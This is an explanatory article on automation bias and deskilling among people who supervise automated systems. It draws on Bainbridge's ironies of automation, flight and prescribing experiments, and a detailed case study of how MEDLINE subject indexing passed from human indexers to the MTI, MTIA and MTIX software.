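# Deskilling and automation bias in human supervision of automated systems

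## What automation bias and deskilling are

Automation bias and deskilling are two problems that arise when people supervise machines that do work people used to do. A person shows automation bias when they rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. Deskilling can mean that a worker loses an ability through disuse or that a job changes so that it requires less ability, and writers on automation often shift between the two meanings. Much of the classic research concerns pilots and industrial plant operators. The same questions now come up when a doctor reads a scan that an AI system has already marked, or when a programmer approves code that an AI system has written.

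A clerk in a records office might spend ten years reading incoming documents and putting each into one of several hundred categories. Her employer then buys software that proposes a category, and she now approves the proposal or enters a different one. She has become a supervisor, a person who monitors or checks an automated system and can correct or override it. The software is a decision aid, a system that gives a person an alert, a suggestion or a draft decision. The worry is that she will get worse at spotting wrong categories without the practice of reading and classifying documents herself.

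### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of that worry is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. Four years earlier, operator errors had contributed to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and managers, designers and regulators had called for removing human operators from such systems. Barry Strauch, a retired accident investigator who reviewed the paper's influence in 2017, counts it among the works that explained why doing so would make matters worse.

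In this argument, a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are not chosen for how well they suit a person or fit together. The operator usually still has to monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, published by N. H. Mackworth in 1950, which found that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log is a traditional remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse difficulty is that the company installed the automatic controller because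 it outperforms the operator. It works faster, and on more variables, than the operator can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a controller "an impossible task". If the company automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see how that judgement can be a reliable check.

An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills they no longer practise. Experienced process operators can move a plant to a new output level smoothly with few adjustments, while under a beginner the output swings back and forth around the target. Fine timing fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They build this knowledge by acting and seeing the result, which they can't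 do in a classroom. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. The alarm also sounds when the plant is running abnormally, so the supervisor needs more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

The first supervisors of an automated plant are its former manual operators, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills". The next generation will never have run the plant by hand. In the records office, the clerk's successor will only ever have approved proposals. This is missed learning, in which a beginner fails to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Few training budgets reflect Bainbridge's conclusion that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need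 a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people.

Only a modest number of studies support this argument, and parts of it apply specifically to control rooms. The half-hour limit concerns a display on which almost nothing happens, whereas the clerk sees a new document every few seconds. She also doesn't have to stabilise a dangerous process quickly. The points about memory, feedback and the next generation apply much better to her work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions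 that the person must authorise as the plan runs.

### What the machine does and how closely a person watches

The extent of Bainbridge's problem in an office depends on what the office automates. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) starts from the point that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. The paper divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Designers can set each one anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. Software in the records office might scan the documents and extract the key phrases (gathering and analysing) but leave the clerk to choose the category. It might choose the category and wait for her approval. Or it might also file the document, in which case she finds out about a mistake when somebody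 cannot find the contract.

Supervision also varies in strength. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms: a person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The clerk who clicks on every document is in the loop. She would be on the loop if she watched the stream and opened only the unusual cases, and over the loop if she checked a sample at the end of each month. Approving each case gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. Reviewing samples works at any volume but catches harm to an individual late.

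Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" in different ways. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) ties on-the-loop supervision to low-risk systems, and Mitchell and colleagues use "in the loop" for anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. Someone who reads that a process has "a human in the loop" therefore learns very little about how much checking goes on.

### Relying too much and relying too little

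The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The psychologist Linda Skitka described two kinds of resulting error in *Automation*, the final report of a research agreement with NASA. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. For example, a clerk files a document unread because software that is supposed to flag medical details missed the ones it contains. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's advice without verifying it, or in spite of evidence against it. The clerk makes this error if she approves the software's proposed label of "invoice" for a document whose first page is headed "contract".

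Skitka's group measured both errors with 80 students on a simplified flight task, half of whom had a monitoring aid that prompted them about events. On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the other instruments were always right. Yet over all 100 events, students with the aid gave more correct responses, 88.67 compared with 83.68. Automation bias is a pattern in people's errors, and finding it does not show that they would do better without the machine.

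Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system less often than its actual error rate warrants. A clerk who checks one document in fifty is complacent if the software gets one in ten wrong, but perhaps sensible if it gets one in a hundred thousand wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central role.

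People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice that is right, or at least better than their own judgement. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns against both blind acceptance and rejection on principle, and notes that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines *misuse* as overreliance on automation and *disuse* as neglect or underuse of it. False alarms commonly cause disuse. Suppose software reviews 1,000 classifications, ten of which are wrong, and flags nine of the ten along with 5 per cent of the correct ones. The clerk then receives almost 60 alerts, about 50 of them false. If she learns from experience to ignore them, she will miss the nine real errors as well. Disuse can also stem mainly from pride in a skill. Bainbridge knew of an automated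 plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

Parasuraman and Riley also named what Bainbridge's designer does. They call it automation *abuse*, which means automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

### Two meanings of deskilling

The sociological sense of deskilling goes back to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), where it refers to a management strategy of redesigning work so that less skilled people can do it, in order to gain control and save money. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) therefore avoid the word in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* and use "skill erosion" for a worker's loss of an ability.

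A job can come to require less skill without the worker losing any, and a worker can lose skill that the job still requires. If an employer simplifies a clerk's job so that a school leaver could do it, the clerk still has all her skills right after the change. Conversely, an airline may require full manual skill of its pilots while that skill fades for lack of manual flying. Bainbridge described both, but used the word "deskilled" only for the job that automation reduces to monitoring. She observed that people in such jobs insist on high pay as the last remaining symbol of their status.

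Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, used a simple model to try to determine whether a given tool lowers the skill a job needs. Someone who works with an AI system may have to formulate an input, evaluate the output, and edit it, and expertise can matter at each step. If the input is ready-made, the output is easy to judge, and nobody needs to edit it, a novice with the tool performs about as well as an expert. Crowston and Bolici call this a levelling effect. If a step demands knowledge, experts may gain more from the tool than novices do, which they call a multiplier effect.

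They sorted a small set of studies by these steps and labelled about half of the cases deskilling. In the largest study, a chat assistant for 5,179 customer support agents raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14 per cent overall and by 34 per cent among novice and low-skilled agents, while the most skilled gained little. By contrast, in a study of people who assign billing codes to medical records, a job much like the clerk's, experienced coders benefited more from software that proposed codes, because they could weed out the wrong proposals faster. They counted only one case as upskilling, in which an AI system made the first telephone call to possible credit card customers and left the selling to human agents. The best agents in that case were 2.8 times as likely as the worst to make a sale.

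The same software could therefore make the clerk's job require less skill or more. Her ten years of experience matter little if anyone who reads the document can see whether the proposed category fits, but they matter a lot if the scheme has many near-duplicate categories and the software often picks a plausible wrong one. Her employer could also let the software file the routine documents and give her only the hard ones, which would make the job more demanding than it was.

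Crowston and Bolici's step from levelling to deskilling is weak. They call levelling deskilling because a worker no longer needs much skill to perform well. That is a fair inference about the job, but it doesn't show whether the experts lost any ability. They also leave open whether novices who work with such a system learn to do the task without it.

### How the two problems may feed each other

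Automation bias affects how a supervisor acts now, while deskilling reduces what the supervisor can do later. Each could plausibly lead to the other. A clerk who approves without reading gets less practice at classifying and becomes worse at recognising a wrong category, which gives her more reason to accept whatever the software proposes. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, asserts the first part of this cycle, that repeated acts of automation bias, each perhaps reasonable by itself, wear away the skill.

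Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used the history of one accounting firm, where software had for years handled the accounts for fixed assets such as buildings and equipment, to model deskilling as a feedback loop. In their model, accountants who rely on the software become complacent. They pay less attention to what the software does, to their own knowledge and to the output, so their skill declines. The task then becomes harder to do by hand, which makes the software still more attractive. A second loop involves the managers, who saw good performance and no visible fault and so did not enforce training. The loss of skill became apparent only after the firm had replaced the software. The account is persuasive, but it rests on a single firm and largely on what the staff recalled.

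Deskilling may not require carelessness. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that foresees the loss of skill and lets it happen. Let K stand for human skill, G for the precision of an automated checker, and m for the probability of missing an error while the checker works. Under stated conditions, ∂²m/∂K∂G > 0. This means that the better the checker, the less an extra unit of human skill reduces missed errors, and the less reason the organisation has to keep its staff in practice. In the paper's numerical illustration, a better checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it works. The organisation then drops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75.0 per cent in the organisation with the worse checker. These figures are calculated from the model's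 assumptions and were not observed in a workplace.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the loop could extend to the machine. If developers train AI systems on users' approvals, careless approvals would reward output that is easy to approve.

For now the loop is a hypothesis, and each link in it could be wrong. Careful approval might give the clerk enough practice to preserve her skill at classifying, or it might exercise a different ability, in which case she would lose the skill however carefully she checked. Weaker skill may not lead to weaker checking, either. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment in which more experienced recruiters did worse than less experienced ones when using the more accurate of two AI systems. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that skill protects against overreliance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds the field evidence on lost skill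 thin and contested.

Gan and Gan warn against confusing three kinds of reviewer who may all miss the same error: one has lost track of the current situation, one defers to the aid, and one is no longer competent. They conclude that no existing study isolates the effect of a change in practice on a person's later ability to find errors alone. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same supervisors over time, record how much of the work they still do themselves, and test them repeatedly with the aid switched off.

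## How medical indexing passed from people to software

The US National Library of Medicine long employed people in much the same job as the invented records-office clerk. They read articles for MEDLINE, the library's database of biomedical research, and recorded what each one was about. Between 2002 and 2024, the library handed most of that work to software in four stages. Librarians who depend on the database have studied the results closely, so this is a good case study of automating a skilled information job.

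### What an indexer does

Subject indexing means deciding what a document is about and assigning it terms from a fixed list, called a controlled vocabulary. MEDLINE uses Medical Subject Headings, or MeSH. A searcher who enters the MeSH term Myocardial Infarction also finds articles that use only the phrase "heart attack". The terms also help keep out irrelevant articles. If an abstract mentions diabetes only because the researchers excluded patients who had it, a search for the word "diabetes" still finds the article, but a careful indexer would not have assigned it the diabetes term.

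An indexer starts by reading the article itself, not just the abstract. They decide which topics it covers in substance and look for the most specific MeSH term for each. They attach subheadings (such as "surgery" to Appendix), mark the main topics, and add check tags, standard labels for a study's subjects such as Humans, Female or Aged. A typical article received 10 to 15 terms. For *User-centered Evaluation of the Medical Text Indexing (MTI) System*, Ruiz and Aronson asked indexers in 2007 to rate 16 of their tasks. Reading and understanding the article took more time than any other task, including assigning the terms.

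One article from 2002 was about children with a form of spina bifida. Surgeons had given them an appendicostomy, an opening through the appendix for flushing out the bowel, and the MeSH vocabulary had no term for that operation. Software that the National Library of Medicine was testing offered Ostomy, a broad term for surgical openings, but the indexer chose the narrower Enterostomy, an opening into the intestine. The library's *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MTI* (2002) describes the case and suggests that the indexer may have seen where the operation would belong in the vocabulary, next to colostomy and ileostomy.

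Indexers also found topics that the abstract left out. In *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023) ran the titles and abstracts of 20 articles from the year 2000 through a 2011 version of the library's software. For a nursing article on genetic counselling, the indexer had assigned 13 terms and the software four. The indexer's terms included Child, Pregnancy and Prenatal Diagnosis, none of which the 83-word abstract mentions.

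### Four stages

In 2002 the library gave its indexers a decision aid, the Medical Text Indexer (MTI). It matched phrases in the title and abstract to MeSH terms, and added terms that indexers had given to similar articles. In a 1997 trial, the suggestions had appeared as terms already selected, and indexers had to correct the list as they would a novice's work, which was an extra burden. The designers learned from this, and in the 2002 version indexers could open the list and click on terms, or ignore it.

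For 14 journals, the library went back in 2011 to something like the 1997 arrangement. Wilson recounts in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* that MTI assigned the terms and an indexer then reviewed them. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 publications for *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* and report that this covered 51 journals by 2015. A person still looked at each of these articles, but the job was now to find errors and omissions in a finished draft.

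In the third stage, software assigned terms to records before anyone had checked them. *Filtering failure* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2025) reports that the library tried fully automated indexing on eight journals in 2019, extended it to 40 per cent of journals in 2021 and to all of them by April 2022. The new version, MTIA, used a dictionary of terms and synonyms and hundreds of rules that people had refined over the years, mostly from indexers' feedback. For example, the word "patients" normally triggered the tag Humans, but a rule blocked this in veterinary journals, where the patients are more often animals. The library's staff, now called curators, chose which records to review afterwards and corrected them. Their selection covered articles on genes and proteins, clinical trials, known ambiguities and some random samples.

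In April 2024 the library replaced MTIA with MTIX, a neural network, which is a program that learns statistical patterns from examples instead of following written rules. The library trained it on millions of MEDLINE records from 2007 to 2022. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024), curators review about a third of the records, concentrating on those that matter most to searchers, such as systematic reviews, clinical trials and articles about genes. Normally, nobody assesses the articles in the other two-thirds individually.

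Removing people from routine indexing has made it harder to train software to assign new MeSH terms. A neural network needs many examples of articles with and without a term before it can assign that term. The National Library of Medicine (2024) said at a public question session that it could not supply those examples because its staff no longer indexed large numbers of articles by hand. For new terms it used word matching and written rules instead, while looking for other ways to generate examples. MTIX depends on the past work of people who indexed by hand, much as the automated plants Bainbridge described depended on operators who had learned the process by hand.

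### How indexers used the suggestions

The 2002 experiment is the best record of how the suggestions affected indexers' work. Ten volunteers, whose experience ranged from less than two years to more than twenty, each indexed one issue of a journal in their own field. MTI suggested 7,216 headings for 272 articles, and 2,099 of those appeared in the finished records. The volunteers judged that the suggestions covered the article's purpose in 37 per cent of cases, partly covered it in 53 per cent and missed it in 10 per cent.

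Several of the ten volunteers liked clicking on terms instead of typing them. Others doubted that this helped much, and one pointed out that the slow part of indexing is deciding on the right terms. Six worried about being misled. One reported "considering terms that I ordinarily wouldn't have indexed", and another said that using the list "was like revising rather than indexing". After finishing each article, the volunteers filled in a questionnaire about suggestions they had turned down. Four of them then went back and added one of the terms. The questionnaire may have usefully reminded them of a term or nudged them towards one the article did not need, but the experiment could not show which.

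By 2007 indexers differed widely in how much they used MTI. Ruiz and Aronson contacted 127 of them for a survey, and 48 answered. Of these, 28 consulted MTI for at least half of their articles and 20 seldom or never did. Less experienced indexers used the suggestions more and found them more helpful, and several people used them for subjects they knew less well. One respondent thought MTI might help a newcomer who did not know the vocabulary but would be more of a hindrance to a proficient indexer. Some indexers who supervised others compared MTI's suggestions with their colleagues' work to see whether anyone was relying on them too heavily.

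Of the 28 regular users, 19 agreed that MTI had improved their skills as indexers, while none of the other 20 did. Yet only six of the regular users had confidence in its accuracy, and 12 said it encouraged them to add extraneous terms. Newcomers understandably leaned on the list, since they had the most to gain from it, but they were presumably also the least able to recognise a poor suggestion. The survey can't show whether the list taught them the vocabulary or spared them from learning it, because it collected opinions and did not test how well anyone indexed without the list.

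Wilson cites figures from the library's researchers showing that indexers' use of the suggestions rose from about 16 per cent in 2002 to 62 per cent in 2014. The share of suggestions that were right also rose, from 30 per cent in 2007 to at least 60 per cent in 2014, so the heavier use was not necessarily complacency. It is sensible to rely more on a tool as it improves, as long as users notice where it is still weak.

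### Measuring the software against people

The library judges its software mainly by comparing its terms with a human indexer's terms for the same article. Suppose an article reports on exercise classes to prevent falls in nursing homes. The indexer assigns ten terms: Humans, Male, Female, Aged, Aged 80 and over, Accidental Falls, Nursing Homes, Exercise Therapy, Postural Balance and Muscle Strength. The software assigns eight: Humans, Male, Female, Aged, Accidental Falls, Nursing Homes, Exercise and Seasons. It assigns Seasons because it mistakes "fall" for autumn, an error Wilson found in a real record.

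Six terms match. *Precision* is the share of the software's terms that are right, here 6/8 = 0.75. *Recall* is the share of the right terms that the software found, here 6/10 = 0.60. The *F-score* combines the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

This kind of average stays close to the lower figure when the two are far apart. If the software had assigned only Humans and Aged, its precision would be 1.0 and its recall 0.2. Their ordinary average is 0.6, but the F-score is 0.33.

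Giustini and colleagues report that the F-score of the library's software rose from 0.38 in 2007 to 0.74 in 2024. The software did improve, but part of the rise comes from a change in its purpose. Early versions produced a long list for a person to pick from. In the 2002 experiment the list averaged about 26 headings per article, while the finished records averaged 14, so even a list containing every right heading could not have had a precision much above 53 per cent. The library tuned MTIA, by contrast, to leave out doubtful terms. On a test set of about 32,000 articles, its precision was 74 per cent and its recall only 49 per cent. MTIX had a precision of 76 per cent and a recall of 72 per cent, so nearly all of the latest gain consists of terms that MTIA would have missed.

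An F-score of 0.74 measures agreement with one indexer, so it does not mean that a quarter of the terms are wrong. A second indexer would often have chosen differently, because MeSH has many overlapping terms and people disagree about which minor topics deserve one. The score also treats every disagreement alike. In the invented record, Exercise counts as an error just as Seasons does, although Exercise would lead many searchers to the right article. If a reviewer accepts Exercise as a fair substitute for Exercise Therapy, precision rises to 0.88, recall to 0.70 and the F-score to 0.78.

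The National Library of Medicine carried out that kind of review on 185 articles, asking indexers to judge each difference between MTIX's terms and the original ones. The indexers rated almost two-thirds of MTIX's extra terms as equal to or better than the original indexing, and only 12 per cent as outright errors. These ratings raised MTIX's precision from 72 to 88 per cent. Almost two-thirds of the original terms that MTIX left out were concepts it had missed, and recall rose by only two points, to 69 per cent.

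This was a small internal check, which the library had no plans to publish. Its reviewers saw the software's terms and judged whether each was acceptable. That is an easier test to pass than a comparison with terms chosen by someone indexing the article afresh, and reviewers prone to automation bias would accept too many terms. The larger comparisons have a related weakness. The library took care to train MTIX only on records that people had indexed, without input from MTIA, but since 2002 those people had been able to see MTI's suggestions while they worked. Some of the agreement between indexers and software may therefore come from indexers having accepted earlier suggestions. Chen and colleagues chose articles from 2000 to avoid this problem.

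Software trained on people's decisions also does best where people were consistent. The library's indexers applied check tags and publication types fairly consistently, and MTIX has F-scores of 87 and 88 per cent on these. The indexers varied most in their choice of subheadings, where MTIX performs worse.

### The errors that librarians found

Librarians outside the National Library of Medicine asked the more practical question of whether a sensible search would find the article. For *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of records that MTIA had indexed in early 2023 and no curator had reviewed. They excluded records that had too little information or fell outside clinical health, which left 711. Two librarians read the title and abstract of each, noted the main concepts, and only then looked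 at the terms MTIA had assigned.

The terms were adequate for 377 records and inadequate for 334, or 47 per cent. The most common fault, in 307 records, was that a significant concept had no term. An article about a video for teaching people about chronic urticaria (persistent hives) had no term for education but did have the term Copper, probably because the disease was abbreviated to CU. A study of older patients *without* cancer was indexed with cancer as a main topic.

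The 47 per cent figure is good evidence that many unreviewed records from that period lacked terms a searcher would expect, but it doesn't show that people would have done better. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues did not put human-indexed records through the same test, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed it. They were experienced searchers, not trained indexers, and they did not require the two librarians to agree on an article's main concepts. Their sample left out the records that curators had corrected, and the library has since replaced MTIA.

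Wilson studied one MeSH term, Malus, the genus of apple trees. Of 1,705 automatically indexed records with that term, 135 (8 per cent) had nothing to do with apples. Of these, 80 used a figure of speech such as "bad apples", 23 referred to the company Apple, and one mentioned Isaac Newton. Wilson chose the term because people so often use the word "apple" figuratively, so 8 per cent is not an error rate for MeSH terms in general. Giustini and colleagues wrongly attribute these errors to MTIX, which had indexed only 82 of the records, all correctly.

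Askin and colleagues did include human indexing for comparison. People who compile systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, often use a filter that discards any record with an animal term but without the tag Humans. The three librarians went through the discarded records from 2021 and 2022 looking for studies of people:

| How the record was indexed | Discarded records | Human studies among them | Clinical randomised trials in people |
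|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.38%) |
| By software, then reviewed by a curator | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.23%) |
| By a person | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.20%) |

Human indexers lost some studies, but software alone lost them at nearly twice the rate, and it lost randomised trials, usually the most valuable kind for a reviewer, at about seven times the rate. A common cause was an abstract that mentioned earlier work on animals. The reviewed records look almost as good as the human ones, which is encouraging. However, the three groups contained different articles and the library chooses which to review, so the gap between reviewed and unreviewed records is not a reliable measure of what the curators contributed.

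Giustini and colleagues report that the same three librarians later repeated the exercise for MTIX and found it significantly more accurate than MTIA at distinguishing human from animal studies. *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer* (Amar-Zifkin and Landry, 2026) describes a broader test, which repeats the 711-record study on a large sample indexed by MTIX, this time with the librarians agreeing on the main concepts first. The results were still forthcoming in June 2026. So far, most of the evidence on MTIX's overall quality comes from the library itself. The library acknowledges that MTIX is less reliable on the tags for newborns, adolescents, young adults and people over 80, probably because abstracts often don't give enough detail about age.

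### What the library gained and what searchers took on

Before full automation, a new article typically waited one to three months for its MeSH terms, and the backlog had peaked at more than 850,000 articles. The wait is now about a day and the backlog is gone. The volume would have been hard to manage without automation. MEDLINE added 734,052 indexed citations in 2013 and 1,279,327 in 2023. At $10 an article, a figure Amar-Zifkin and colleagues quote from earlier research, indexing the 2023 total by hand would have cost nearly $13 million. Articles in the backlog had no MeSH terms, so a MeSH search could not find them. The fair comparison for automated indexing is therefore human indexing with these delays, rather than a perfect human index.

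Some of the work has moved to the people who search. A missing term does more harm than a wrong one, because searchers can skip an irrelevant article but have no reason to suspect that an article they never see exists. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues say that someone looking for research on visually impaired people can no longer count on the precise term. They have to add broader terms such as Vision Disorders and Eye Diseases, search for words in titles and abstracts, and sift through the extra results. Askin and colleagues advise reviewers who can manage the volume to stop using the animal filter until the indexing improves. Wilson suggests giving authors some of the work too, by having librarians advise them to put MeSH terms in their abstracts and avoid metaphors.

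Extra effort doesn't recover everything. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues give the example of an article on the genetics of epilepsy that was indexed with the term Black or African American on the basis of its full text, although its title and abstract do not mention Black participants. No MEDLINE search service lets users search the full text, so without that term, people looking for research on that group could not find the article. Neither MTIA nor MTIX has had access to full texts, because the library's agreements with publishers do not allow it. MTIX can sometimes predict from the abstract what the rest of an article contains.

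Much less is known about what happened to the indexers. Giustini and colleagues found no study of the effect of automated indexing on labour. The library's records show how the job changed, from reading every article to correcting a selection of the software's output. They do not show whether those who made that change can still index an unfamiliar article from scratch, or how a new curator who has never done so learns to spot a missing term.

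## Why supervisors miss errors: attention, trust and the effort of checking

When a MEDLINE curator reviews a record that software has indexed, she sees the software's terms and decides whether to check them. If she does, she looks for evidence in the article, compares it with the terms, and accepts or overrides them. She can miss an error at any of these steps.

### One prescription, step by step

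The best measurements of the separate steps come from medicine. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, asked 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees to prescribe for fictional patients on a simulated system. Each case had a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students had to prescribe every medicine except any they believed unsafe. On the same screen, they could open a standard drug reference that contained the information they needed to spot the danger.

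The software warned about the dangerous medicine in some cases, but in others it missed that medicine and raised a false alarm about a harmless one. For comparison, students also worked with the software switched off. They knew that the software could be wrong and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed.

| Software | Cases in which students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine | Cases in which they prescribed it |
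|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 47% | 47% |
| Warned correctly | 44% | 8% |
| Missed the danger | 15% | 77% |

When the software failed to warn of a danger, students looked the medicine up only a third as often as when they had no software. Supervisors who see no warning have nothing to react to and may never consider checking. A false alarm at least gives them a specific medicine to check, and students opened the relevant entry in 49 per cent of those cases.

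Of the students who opened the dangerous medicine's entry after the software had missed the danger, 46 per cent prescribed the medicine anyway. Of those who opened an entry that contradicted a false alarm, the same share obeyed the alarm. Lyell and colleagues compare this to "looking-but-not-seeing", an effect reported in earlier studies, where people fail to take in information in front of them because their attention is elsewhere. Some students may not have understood what they read, since 35 per cent of those who opened the entry with the software off also made the error.

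With the software off, students who left the reference entry closed still caught the dangerous medicine 43 per cent of the time, presumably because they knew the drug. When the software was on and missed the danger, students who left the entry closed caught it only 17 per cent of the time. This group now included students who would otherwise have looked the drug up and who probably knew less about it, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. Even if all these extra students had missed the danger and the rest had done as well as before, the group would have caught it about 27 per cent of the time. The lack of a warning seems to have stopped some students from using what they already knew.

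A supervisor who accepts a wrong answer may feel sure of it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of clinicians who worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the system, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### The flight experiments

Psychologists had studied the same errors in simulated flight two decades earlier. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment with 80 students in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They wanted to know whether people miss more events with an aid than they would without one.

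Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing. Half the students had the aid, which announced these events and recommended which button to press.

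Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Students without the aid had no instructions to follow, so they could not make these commission errors. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with it responded correctly 94 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for students without it.

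Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said that results like these should set off alarm bells about modern cockpit design, but the totals are less alarming. The aid gained students about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost them about six on the 12 where it failed. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have had to fail on about 20 events in 100 before they did better without it. Students still got much less from the aid than they could have. Their average score with it was 88.67 out of 100, and a student who obeyed it and never looked at anything else would have scored 88.

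In a follow-up with 144 students, half of the crews were pairs, with a pilot and a co-pilot who shared responsibility for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference either.

Professional pilots show automation bias, as students do in laboratory experiments. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could miss a problem that the automation didn't report or act on a false alert. Those who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were also likely to remember signs they would have expected to see but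 that had never appeared. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning might sincerely recall another instrument confirming the fire. An investigator therefore can't rely on a supervisor's own account to establish whether they checked.

### Where attention goes

Bainbridge worried that people cannot keep watching a display on which nothing happens. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, instead emphasises the problem of having too much else to do. It finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

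The flight task shows how this could work. The marker drifts off target as soon as a student neglects the joystick, but neglecting the gauges usually does no harm because the aid announces most events. Students therefore focus on the joystick. Each flight without a noticeable failure makes this look like the right choice, so an aid with a long record of success leaves its user less prepared for the next failure. The user may also miss a failure they were not looking for, which makes the aid's record seem better than it is.

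The review finds that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure it. A plausible explanation is that expert pilots have just as many tasks competing for their attention, and have probably seen the automation work for longer. Practice with a reliable aid mostly gives them more experience of it working.

However, competing tasks cannot be the whole explanation. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias among people who had only one task, usually a diagnosis in which it was complicated to check whether the machine was right. This pattern is tentative because few of the studies had tested their results statistically against a group without automation. In the prescribing experiment, the earlier analysis, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that interrupting the students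 made no difference to automation bias errors.

### How hard an output is to check

Pilots once checked their position by looking out of the window. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that modern pilots must mainly check whether their displays agree with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing. This is harder, because the same display can mean different things in different modes, and some relevant information may be on another screen.

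In 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg crashed into mountains several miles short of the airport. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which the control unit showed as "-33". But the unit was in a different mode, in which "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The automation followed its settings rather than giving bad advice, but the crash shows why a glance may be a poor check. The number looked right, and a pilot could see the mistake only by also checking the mode.

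Mosier's argument suggests another reason why experience offers limited protection. Experienced pilots can often tell from the view outside that it is time to start descending, because the scene "looks right". This quick recognition works badly on a screen that looks much the same whether the settings are right or wrong, so pilots have to check the settings by slower, deliberate comparison.

The effort of checking also varies in office work. A clerk can see at a glance that a document headed "contract" is not an invoice, but she has to read a 60-page contract to find out whether a summary of it leaves out an important clause. Omissions generally take a lot of work to check for, because the supervisor must do much of the original job to know what is missing. A MEDLINE curator can reject the term Copper in a record about hives in a few seconds. To notice that the record lacks a term for education,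 she has to work out what the article is about.

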